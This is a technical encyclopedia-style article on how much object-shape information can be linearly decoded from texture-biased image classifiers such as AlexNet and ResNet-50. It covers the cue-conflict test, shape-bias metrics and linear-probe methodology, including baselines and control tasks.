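# Linear decodability of object shape from texture-biased image classifiers

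## Texture-biased classifiers and how their bias is measured

Linear decodability of object shape is the accuracy with which a simple linear classifier can identify the shape of the object in an image from a neural network's internal activations. Interest in it grew out of research on convolutional neural networks, the image-recognition systems that dominated computer vision through the 2010s. When the texture in an image points to one category and the shape to another, a convolutional network trained on ordinary photographs usually goes by the texture. For example, it labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant, while people almost always call it a cat. Small classifiers trained on the inner layers of such networks can still recover a good deal of information about shape, which suggests that the networks learn more than texture.

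### From pixels to 1,000 scores

ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. Many of the categories are narrow, with separate ones for tabby cats and Siamese cats. An ImageNet classifier is a sequence of layers. The first layer takes pixel values as input, and each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs, called activations. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and records, at each position, how strongly the local patch matches each filter. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the grid of positions.

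The last layer is linear. If $h$ is the list of activations that reaches it, the score for category $k$ is a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The softmax function turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's answer is the category with the highest probability. Training adjusts all the network's weights together to give the correct label a high probability, and this objective includes no term for shape or texture.

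AlexNet (2012) is one of two architectures that recur in this literature. It has five convolutional layers followed by three linear ones. The output of the last convolutional layer after pooling is called pool3, and its 9,216 numbers keep a coarse 6-by-6 map of the image. The first two linear layers, fc6 and fc7 ("fc" for fully connected), have 4,096 activations each, and the third produces the 1,000 scores.

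ResNet-50, from 2015, is deeper than AlexNet and has five stages. The first is a single convolution with a pooling step. The other four are stacks of three, four, six and three blocks, and each block adds the result of three convolutions to its own input. The fifth stage outputs the pre-pool activations, a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 channels at each position. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions to produce the post-pool activations. A single linear layer turns these averages into scores, whereas AlexNet has three layers of weights after pool3.

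### The cue-conflict test

The standard evidence for texture bias comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tested images with the texture removed, such as black silhouettes and edge drawings, which networks recognised much less often than people did. That result is hard to interpret, because a network trained on photographs may fail on such images simply because they are unlike its training images. So they built images with roughly natural statistics in which shape and texture indicate different classes.

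Geirhos and colleagues made the combined images from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. Both sets covered the same sixteen categories: five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, clock, bottle, knife and keyboard). For animals, a texture picture was typically a patch of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, which often have no distinctive surface, it showed many objects of the same kind, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in their study classified correctly, so a network's failure to classify a combined image by shape could not come from a failure to recognise the original object.

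They then combined one picture of each kind by style transfer. This procedure adjusts an image's pixels step by step, using a separate, already trained network to compare the image with both pictures. It brings the image's activations in that network close to those of the object photograph, which preserves the layout of contours. It also brings the correlations between the network's filters, taken over the whole image, close to those of the texture picture. These correlations record which local patterns occur together but not where they occur. This is close to the paper's definition of texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere. The paper defines shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the outline.

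There are 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape category and texture category. The analysis excludes the 80 images in which the two categories match, leaving 1,200 true conflicts.

A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 categories, but the test has only sixteen, so the network's scores must be converted. Geirhos and colleagues assigned ImageNet categories to the sixteen using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Tabby cat, for example, counts as cat. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) describes a version of the test that adds up the probabilities of all the ImageNet categories assigned to each of the sixteen and takes the one with the largest sum as the answer. ImageNet categories that fit none of the sixteen are ignored. For example, Geirhos and colleagues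 showed ResNet-50 an image of a cat with elephant skin, and it gave 63.9% Indian elephant, 26.4% indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% black swan. The indri probability doesn't count toward the sixteen-way answer. No kind of cat made the top three, although the same network had given the original photograph of the cat 71.1% tabby cat.

Ten people took the test under laboratory conditions. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to cut short further visual processing. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click one of sixteen icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Among the human answers that matched one of the two cues, 95.9% matched the shape. For the convolutional networks, the figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A different group of people, told to ignore the shapes and click on the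 texture, still answered mostly by shape. The networks' preference for texture also appeared in much deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection.

Cue-conflict images have known weaknesses, and the finding of texture bias is disputed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that people often cannot recognise the cues in these images. Using its own cleaner images, the paper finds that ResNet-50 is about evenly balanced between shape and texture.

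### Shape match, texture match and shape bias

Three numbers summarise a network's answers. Shape match is the share of all cue-conflict images that the network assigns to the shape category. Texture match is the share that it assigns to the texture category. Shape bias puts the two together:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape matches}}{\text{shape matches} + \text{texture matches}}$$

Researchers call a network texture-biased when this falls below 50%.

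Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the usual way, on random crops that each covered between 8% and 100% of a photograph's area. Its shape match was 11.7% and its texture match was 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. Of its answers on the 1,200 images, about 140 matched the shape and about 580 matched the texture. The other 480 or so matched neither, and the formula excludes them.

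That last group is large for every network they tested with this recipe:

| Network | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| VGG16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 15.1% | 50.2% | 34.7% | 23.1% |

AlexNet's shape bias is five points higher than that of Inception-ResNet v2, a much more accurate network, but its shape match is only 1.3 points higher. Most of the gap comes from AlexNet predicting the texture label less often. Shape bias can therefore change with little change in shape match, so both the shape and texture match rates are worth checking when a paper reports them.

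Scores for the same architecture also vary between papers. AlexNet scores 42.9% in the original study and 28.2% here, and the two groups used separately trained copies of the network. Training details matter within a single paper too. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on central crops, with the architecture unchanged, it reached 28.4%. Small differences between scores from different papers probably mean very little.

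All of these quantities depend only on which category scores highest after the final linear layer. Suppose two networks have the same low shape bias. In the first, a cat and a car that both have elephant skin produce nearly identical post-pool activations, so no later step could separate them. In the second, the two images produce clearly different activations, but the weights for "elephant" favor wrinkled grey skin so strongly that "elephant" scores highest for both. The cue-conflict test gives these networks the same result, even though only the second has kept the shape information.

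Geirhos and colleagues write that ResNet-50 "learns a texture-based representation" on ImageNet. This is a claim about the network's internals, but their evidence is mostly behavioural, and they don't sharply distinguish the two. Hermann and colleagues make the distinction explicit, noting that a network whose classification decisions are biased toward texture may still represent shape in its earlier layers.

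### Raising the shape bias

If networks rely on texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet images correctly, then training them on images whose texture doesn't predict the label should make them rely on it less. Geirhos and colleagues built such a training set, Stylized ImageNet, by repainting every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434 and keeping the original label. The large contours mostly survive, but the local texture no longer predicts the category. The researchers chose a different style-transfer method from the one used for the cue-conflict images, both because it was faster and to avoid testing a network on the same kind of artificial image it had trained on.

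BagNets provided a check that the texture was gone. They are variants of ResNet-50 that combine evidence from small patches without using the patches' arrangement. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-five accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized ImageNet. The corresponding figures for an unrestricted ResNet-50 were 92.9% and 79.0%. Local patches alone are therefore of little use for classifying the repainted images, though a network that can relate distant parts of the image still does fairly well.

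On the cue-conflict test, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% with no change to the architecture. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both image sets together raised it to 74.6%.

By 2026, published shape bias scores covered almost the whole range. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for three models from about 2022 and 2023: 60% for a large OpenCLIP model trained on images with captions, 87% for Google's ViT-22B, and 99% for Imagen, an image generator that researchers adapted to classify. People score 96%. Shape bias depends on training as well as architecture and scale. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), a plain ResNet-50 scored 90% when its training started with images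 as blurred, faint and colourless as a newborn's vision and gradually sharpened them, compared with 34% after ordinary training. Texture bias therefore remains typical of conventionally trained convolutional networks, but it isn't a fixed property of image classifiers.

These results don't settle what a texture-biased network contains. The jump from 22% to 81% could mean that training on Stylized ImageNet created new shape features. It could also mean that the training gave more weight to features already learned from ordinary ImageNet, which is plausible because the network started from ImageNet-trained weights. A result from Wolff and colleagues suggests the second explanation. When they blurred the test images for a standard ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, its shape bias rose to 80% with no change to its weights. Blurring removes fine texture, so some of that rise must come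 from the loss of texture matches, and the ratio alone does not show how many shape matches replaced them. Still, an unmodified network that relies mostly on shape once the texture fades presumably has some shape information.

The layers of a texture-biased network may lack information about shape, or they may contain it but texture outweighs it when the final layer computes its scores.

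## How a linear readout measures what a layer contains

A second classifier, fitted to the activations of a single layer, can separate these two possibilities. If it correctly identifies the shape in images it was not fitted on, the layer carries information about shape, whatever category the network outputs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought this technique to computer vision. They fitted a linear classifier, which they called a probe, to each layer of a trained image network and recorded how well it predicted the image's category from that layer alone. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without changing what they measure. Their probes predicted the categories the network was trained on, but they noted that the labels could be anything. To measure shape, researchers use the shape labels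 of cue-conflict images.

### Fitting the readout

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher runs each cue-conflict image through the network and records the activations of one layer as a single list of numbers, $h$. For a convolutional layer, the list contains every channel at every position. The readout turns this list into sixteen probabilities:

$$p(h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

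This has the same form as the network's own last layer, but $W$ has sixteen rows of weights, one for each shape category, instead of 1,000. Fitting the readout means finding the $W$ and $b$ that minimise

$$L(W, b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $y_i$ is the correct label of image $i$. The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the readout gives the correct category a low probability. The second term is the regularization term, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. The constant $\lambda$, known as the weight decay, sets the size of the penalty.

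The researcher then fits a separate readout to the same activations with texture labels. For a cat with elephant skin, the correct label is "cat" for the shape readout and "elephant" for the texture readout. Each shape appears equally often with each of the other fifteen textures, so texture is almost no help in predicting shape. Knowing the texture rules out only one shape, which would raise the accuracy of a guess from 1 in 16 (6.25%) to 1 in 15 (6.7%).

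Hermann and colleagues followed this procedure for AlexNet and ResNet-50. For each combination of layer and task, they first looked for a good learning rate and then tried different weight decays. They trained each readout for 90 passes through the training images in batches of 64, or about 1,000 updates.

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Because the loss is convex, fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the learning rate mostly determines how close the readout gets to the best solution in the time available. Weight decay changes the solution itself. Too little can let the readout rely on accidental details of the training images, while too much shrinks the weights towards zero and makes the sixteen probabilities nearly equal. Searching separately for each layer matters because layers differ in the scale and number of their activations, and a setting that suits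 one layer could make another look worse than it is.

The split between training and test images determines what kind of generalisation the test accuracy measures. Hermann and colleagues averaged results over five splits. Each split held out some examples of shapes and textures but kept every category in the training set, leaving 716 images for training and about 483 for testing. These sizes are consistent with holding out one of the ten photographs in each shape category and one of the three pictures in each texture category, then testing on every image that uses either. That would put $1 - \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{2}{3}$, or 40%, of the images in the test set.

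If this is the rule, the shape and texture readouts are tested differently. About three quarters of the test images would show an object photograph that also appears in the training set with another texture, while only about a sixth would reuse a texture picture from training. Most of the shape test would then measure whether the readout can recognise familiar contours under a new texture, and only about a quarter would measure whether it can recognise a new object, such as a cat not shown in training. This makes small differences between shape and texture accuracy hard to interpret.

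The reported accuracies are also slightly inflated, because each is the highest that the readout reached on the held-out images at any point in training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that anyone who uses a test set to choose when to stop training needs another, untouched set to measure the result. In their experiment on handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio used a separate set of 10,000 images to choose the stopping point.

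### Why the readout is linear

The readout is restricted to a weighted sum, although a more powerful classifier might well score higher, because a more powerful classifier could do much of the computation itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough classifier with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, an entire ResNet-50 used as the readout and trained on raw pixels would learn to classify shapes, but its success would reflect the computation inside the readout and reveal very little about the pixels. A linear readout can only weight and add the activations it receives, so the network must already have done any more complicated computation. It also performs the same operation as the network's final layer, so its accuracy is a fair measure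 of what one more linear step could extract.

A layer may contain shape information in a form that no weighted sum can extract, so a low score doesn't show that the information is missing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method in language research, reports that some researchers prefer simple classifiers, while others argue that the most complex one gives the best estimate of the total information in a layer. The two groups are mostly measuring different quantities, which matters when comparing layers.

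The total information about shape cannot increase with depth. Mutual information, $I(S; h)$, is the number of bits by which knowing the activations $h$ reduces uncertainty about the shape $S$, for an observer with unlimited computing power. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and nothing else, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(S; h_2) \le I(S; h_1) \le I(S; \text{image})$$

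Linear decodability often increases with depth. When Alain and Bengio used linear readouts to predict ImageNet categories from the layers of a ResNet-50, the error was 99% from the input pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. They averaged each channel over all positions to keep the readouts small, so later layers supplied more numbers (256 after the first block and 2,048 after the last). This may explain some of the improvement. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% within the network's fourth stage, where every block outputs 1,024 channels.

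Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition of information that fits this behaviour. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction rules that an observer can use. The observer's remaining uncertainty about $S$ is the lowest average loss that any rule in the set achieves, and the usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty:

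$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](S)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid h)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear readouts, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S \mid h)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that a linear readout could reach with unlimited data. With sixteen equally common shapes, the uncertainty about shape without the activations is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If a readout had an average cross-entropy of 1.5 bits on new images, the layer would contain at least $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$ bits of linearly usable information about shape, apart from sampling error.

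Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no usable information for an observer who could already break the code, but it adds a lot for a human reader who couldn't.

The smallest example of this in a neural network uses the XOR function, which is 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. Let $a$ and $b$ be two neighbouring pixels, each either dark (0) or bright (1). XOR then indicates whether there is an edge between them. A linear classifier would need a score $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ that is positive for an edge and negative otherwise, which gives four conditions:

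- $c < 0$, when both pixels are dark
- $w_1 + c > 0$, when only $a$ is bright
- $w_2 + c > 0$, when only $b$ is bright
- $w_1 + w_2 + c < 0$, when both are bright

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. Adding the first and last gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c < 0$, so no choice of weights works. Now add one nonlinear layer with two units, $h_1 = \max(0, a + b)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, a + b - 1)$:

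| $a$ | $b$ | Edge? | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted sum $h_1 - 2h_2$ is 1 exactly when there is an edge, so a linear readout with a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes. The layer also discards information, since its output is the same whichever pixel is the bright one. If all four inputs are equally likely, the pixels carry 2 bits and the hidden units carry 1.5. Mutual information with the edge label is 1 bit both before and after the layer, but the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. It is 0 on the raw pixels because the linear readout with the lowest cross-entropy gives a probability of one half to every input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, also use XOR as the "difficult" feature in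 experiments on which features a network learns.

### More dimensions than images

A linear readout is simple in form, but it can still have a huge number of weights. With 716 training images and sixteen categories, the layers that Hermann and colleagues studied compare as follows:

| Layer | Values per image | Weights in $W$ | Values per training image available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet pool3 | 9,216 | 147,456 | 13 |
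| AlexNet fc6 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 6 |
| AlexNet fc7 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 6 |
| ResNet-50 pre-pool | 100,352 | 1,605,632 | 140 |
| ResNet-50 post-pool | 2,048 | 32,768 | 3 |

The last column divides the length of $h$ by the number of training images. It is above 1 for every layer, which means that a readout can probably fit the training images perfectly whatever their labels. Put the activations of the $n$ training images into a matrix $X$ with one row per image and $d$ columns. For category $k$, let $t_k$ be a list with a 1 for each image in the category and a 0 for each of the others. A set of weights that solves

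$$X w_k = t_k$$

reproduces those labels exactly. If $d \ge n$ and the images are in general position, so that no row of $X$ is a weighted sum of the other rows, this equation has a solution for any $t_k$. Solving it for all sixteen categories gives a readout with 100% training accuracy. The labels could be shapes, textures or the results of rolling a sixteen-sided die.

Only accuracy on held-out images, not training accuracy, therefore counts as evidence here. Zhang and colleagues trained an entire Inception network on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories, after assigning the images random labels. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on new ones, about what guessing would give.

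A readout can still generalize when it has more dimensions than training images. Among the solutions that fit those images, weight decay favors ones with small weights, which can't depend heavily on a small quirk of one image. Xu and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression with bounded weights. Their bound on the error in estimating usable information from $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and it depends on the total size of the activations but not directly on the number of dimensions. Activations with more dimensions do tend to have a larger total size, so small weights only partly protect against overfitting.

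Researchers can also shorten the list of activations. Some early layers of Inception v3 have so many that the weights of a single readout would take up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio kept a random 1,000 activations per layer for that network, and for ResNet-50 they averaged each channel over positions. Both methods affect the results. A random 1,000 is a quarter of a layer with 4,000 activations but only about 0.2% of one with 426,320, and averaging discards where in the image each feature occurred.

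ResNet-50's post-pool activations are averages of its pre-pool activations over 49 positions, so a pre-pool readout can reproduce any post-pool readout exactly by dividing each weight evenly among those positions. Given unlimited data and a fitting procedure that finds the most accurate weights, pre-pool accuracy would therefore be at least as high as post-pool accuracy. It could be lower with 716 images, because the pre-pool readout has 49 times as many weights to fit. If pre-pool accuracy is still higher, the likely reason is that the arrangement of features across the image, which pooling discards, helps to identify the label.

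### Baselines and control tasks

Held-out accuracy still needs a baseline. The lowest is chance, which is 6.25% for sixteen equally common categories. On 483 test images, random guessing would usually score within about two percentage points of that, so a readout that scores 20% has clearly found information about the category. But beating chance doesn't show where that information came from, because the images themselves contain it.

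A readout fitted directly to pixels tests whether the label is already linearly decodable before the network processes the image. This is a serious possibility for cue-conflict images because each of the 160 object photographs appears in seven or eight of them with different textures. The rough layout of light and dark may stay similar enough across these versions for a linear classifier to match one with another. If the pixel readout did as well as the readout from a deep layer, the deep layer's result would not show that the network had made shape more accessible.

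An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights shows how much of a readout's accuracy comes from the architecture alone. Convolution, pooling and nonlinear units can make categories easier to separate even when the filters are random. In Alain and Bengio's experiment on handwritten digits, the readout's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. The difference in accuracy between the trained and untrained networks is therefore a better measure of what training contributed than the trained network's accuracy alone. Hermann and Lampinen include this baseline in their shape readouts.

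Neither baseline shows how much of the work the readout itself is doing. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for this purpose, using ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its activations. In the control task, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb, for instance. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels, so the readout has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

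$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear readouts with MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which have at least one nonlinear hidden layer:

| Readout from ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
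| Linear, $W$ restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The MLP was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear readout on the real task and more than twenty points more accurate on the meaningless one. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar than the linear readout's. The linear readout also memorised a great deal, but restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 (so that it can use only ten independent directions in the activations) reduced this with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

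Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear readout was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the readout could learn each word's usual part of speech. A difference of a point or two in accuracy between layers is therefore weak evidence about where a network represents a property.

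Control tasks don't automatically transfer to images. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. The simplest version for images, which would label each cue-conflict image at random, would reveal little beyond procedural faults such as duplicate images in the training and test sets. Without such faults, held-out accuracy would stay near 6.25% for any readout, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new images.

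A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would give each of the 160 object photographs a random label and apply it to every image made from that photograph. A readout could then succeed on test images only by identifying individual photographs under new textures. If most test images reuse a photograph from training, as the split sizes imply, accuracy on this control could be far above chance. The gap between real and control accuracy would show how much the readout relies on features shared by different objects of the same class, such as cats, rather than on features of individual objects.

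Selectivity has critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that extracts parts of speech by prompting a language model. The method reaches 74.48% accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. It would have the worst selectivity in the comparison, although the paper's other tests rank it as the method that learns least by itself. The paper suggests that a representation may help with random labels, for example by making words easy to identify, so control accuracy doesn't measure the readout alone. Similarly, a network that represents contours in fine detail would make individual photographs easy to recognise, which would lower its selectivity.

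Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring effort directly. They calculate how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, counting both the readout's complexity and its errors. Random labels take more bits even when a powerful readout eventually fits them. Control tasks are still standard, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend reporting them alongside the simplest adequate readout and checking that the results hold across random seeds and data splits. They also warn against treating successful decoding as proof that the network uses the information.

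## Shape and texture read out of AlexNet and ResNet-50, layer by layer

The main evidence that texture-biased networks contain shape information comes from readouts fitted to AlexNet and ResNet-50. Hermann and Kornblith (2019) reported the results in *Exploring the Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the Hermann, Chen and Kornblith paper. They compare the networks to a fabric salesman who might call an object "velvet" while knowing that it is an armchair.

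Both networks were trained on center crops of ImageNet photographs, which tend to keep the whole object in view. This made them slightly less texture-biased than usual and about six percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs. AlexNet's shape bias was 37.5%, compared with 28.2% after training on random crops. ResNet-50's was 25.9%. (The center-crop ResNet-50 mentioned earlier, with a shape bias of 28.4%, was trained separately.) The results therefore describe somewhat unusual ImageNet classifiers, although both were still clearly texture-biased.

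### What the readouts recovered

At the last convolutional layer of each network, the readouts identified both shape and texture far more often than chance:

| Layer | Shape readout | Texture readout | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet pool3 | 77.9% | 65.6% | 6.25% |
| ResNet-50 pre-pool | 66.2% | 80.9% | 6.25% |

Each figure is an average over five splits, with about 483 test images per split. The shape readout classified about 376 of the 483 correctly for AlexNet and about 320 for ResNet-50. Guessing would have got about 30 right.

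Accuracy on shape then fell from pool3 to fc6 in AlexNet, and again from fc6 to fc7. In ResNet-50, it was lower after pooling than before. Hermann and Kornblith show the sizes of these drops only in a plot, but they describe the later layers as losing shape information while preserving texture.

Hermann and colleagues later fitted readouts to every layer of the same AlexNet. Shape was more decodable than texture throughout the convolutional layers. Texture became more decodable with depth, while the decodability of shape changed less. In the fully connected layers, shape became less decodable and texture became more decodable.

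The fairly flat curve for shape suggests that AlexNet's convolutional layers mostly preserve shape information that was easy to extract from the start. The first layer detects little more than edges and patches of color in small areas of the image. If a readout can already identify many shapes from that layer, it may be using the layout of contours in the image, which the filters pass along, rather than shape features the network built. Readouts fitted to raw pixels or to an untrained AlexNet would test this, but neither was reported. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) concludes that networks encode shape largely in their last few layers, but it used different methods.

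AlexNet and ResNet-50 also differ in which cue is easier to read out. This difference is consistent with their classifications, where AlexNet has the higher shape match and the lower texture match. However, the two layers are not equally easy to fit, because ResNet-50's pre-pool layer has about eleven times as many activations per image as AlexNet's pool3. Texture fills the whole image, so a texture readout can use similar evidence from all 49 positions in the pre-pool layer. A shape readout has to learn what matters at each position, which is harder with only 716 training images. ResNet-50's lower shape accuracy may partly reflect this difficulty.

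### Readouts compared with the networks' own answers

The same two networks gave these answers on cue-conflict images when they classified them in the normal way:

| Network and cue | Network's own answers | Readout, last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, shape | 19.3% | 77.9% |
| AlexNet, texture | 32.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, shape | 15.7% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-50, texture | 44.9% | 80.9% |

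The readouts identified the correct shape about four times as often as the networks did. They also identified the correct texture about twice as often, which means they had advantages that apply to both cues, so shape information left unused by the networks can't explain the whole difference in shape accuracy.

The readouts' biggest advantage is that they were trained on cue-conflict images, while the networks were trained only on photographs. Style transfer changes an image's activations in ways that the network's final layer was never trained to handle, but a readout can adjust to those changes. Shape and texture also had separate readouts. A network outputs one label per image, so its shape match and texture match can't add up to more than 100%. The accuracies of the two AlexNet readouts add up to 143.5%, because both can be correct on the same image.

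The networks also had to choose among 1,000 categories, which the scoring partly allows for by considering only the sixteen test categories. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction across a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. A network's top answer among all 1,000 categories matched the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. Its top answer among the sixteen matched the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%. The 19.3% and 15.7% in the table already reflect this restriction.

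One result in the supplement to Hermann and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of the readout's training. They took another AlexNet, trained on random crops, and fitted a linear classifier to its pool3 activations, this time using ordinary ImageNet photographs with their usual 1,000 labels. On cue-conflict images, the classifier's shape match was 18.2% and its texture match was 36.5%. So a linear classifier on pool3 can score about 18% or about 78% on shape, depending on the images and labels used to train it. The differences between the two AlexNets are unlikely to explain the 60-point gap.

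This also means the layers after pool3 can't be the main reason for AlexNet's low shape match. The ImageNet-trained classifier took its input directly from pool3, where shape is highly decodable, and still rarely classified images by shape.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) measures the same kind of gap in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. It compares readouts trained on natural images with readouts trained on artificial images that isolate one cue. Figure-ground organization means working out which region of an image is the object and which is the background. Training on the artificial images greatly improved the results for convexity, symmetry and parallel contours, but it hardly helped the strongest models with surroundedness, where one region encloses another. According to the paper, a large improvement suggests that the information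 is present but only weakly linked to figure-ground organization.

The same reasoning applies to AlexNet and ResNet-50. Shape is available in their activations, but a classifier trained on ImageNet labels makes little use of it when texture indicates a different class. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) cites the readout experiment for a more modest claim, that a network can classify an image by texture and still contain information about its shape. The results support that claim well, even though the comparison with the networks' own classifications is uneven.

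### Why shape becomes less decodable after the convolutional layers

ResNet-50 computes its post-pool activations by averaging each channel of the pre-pool activations over 49 spatial positions. A linear readout of the pre-pool activations can therefore reproduce any linear readout of the post-pool ones. It can also use spatial arrangement, because it can give each position in a channel its own weight, while a post-pool readout must weight all 49 equally. Averaging removes all differences between positions within a channel, which account for 98,304 of the 100,352 pre-pool dimensions.

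For example, suppose that a channel detects a certain curve, and that the grid has four positions instead of 49:

| Image | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curve, top left | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One curve, bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Faint curves everywhere | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before pooling, a readout can distinguish the three images by subtracting the bottom-right activation from the top-left one, which gives 8, −8 and 0. After pooling, the readout receives only the average, which is 2 for every image. Averaging loses much less information about texture, because a texture has roughly the same statistics wherever it appears.

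Some shape information can survive pooling, because each pre-pool position already combines information from a large part of the image. If a channel responds to a whole bicycle wheel, its average still indicates a wheel somewhere in the image. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found evidence of this in the average-pooled activations of several vision models. They learned a linear transformation that divides the activations into a "content" part, a "style" part and a remainder. They tested it on images of the same scenes repainted in many styles, checking whether an image's nearest neighbors in each part shared its scene or its style. They conclude that content and style occupy separable subspaces, even though the same neurons contribute to both. This is only indirect evidence about shape, because their definition of content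 also includes object identity and spatial layout.

The drop at pooling may be larger for cue-conflict images than for other images because of how they are made. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer adds texture to the background as well as the object. If the object covers a third of the grid, its contours affect roughly a third of the activations in each average, while the texture affects all of them.

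In AlexNet, by contrast, each fc6 unit has a separate weight for every position in pool3, so fc6 could in principle preserve the arrangement of features. But it has only 4,096 units for 9,216 inputs, so its weighted sums must discard at least 5,120 dimensions. It then sets negative values to zero. The next layer, fc7, has as many units as inputs, so its size alone doesn't force it to lose anything. The two layers made shape harder to decode, although they are nonlinear and could have made it easier, as the hidden layer did in the XOR example.

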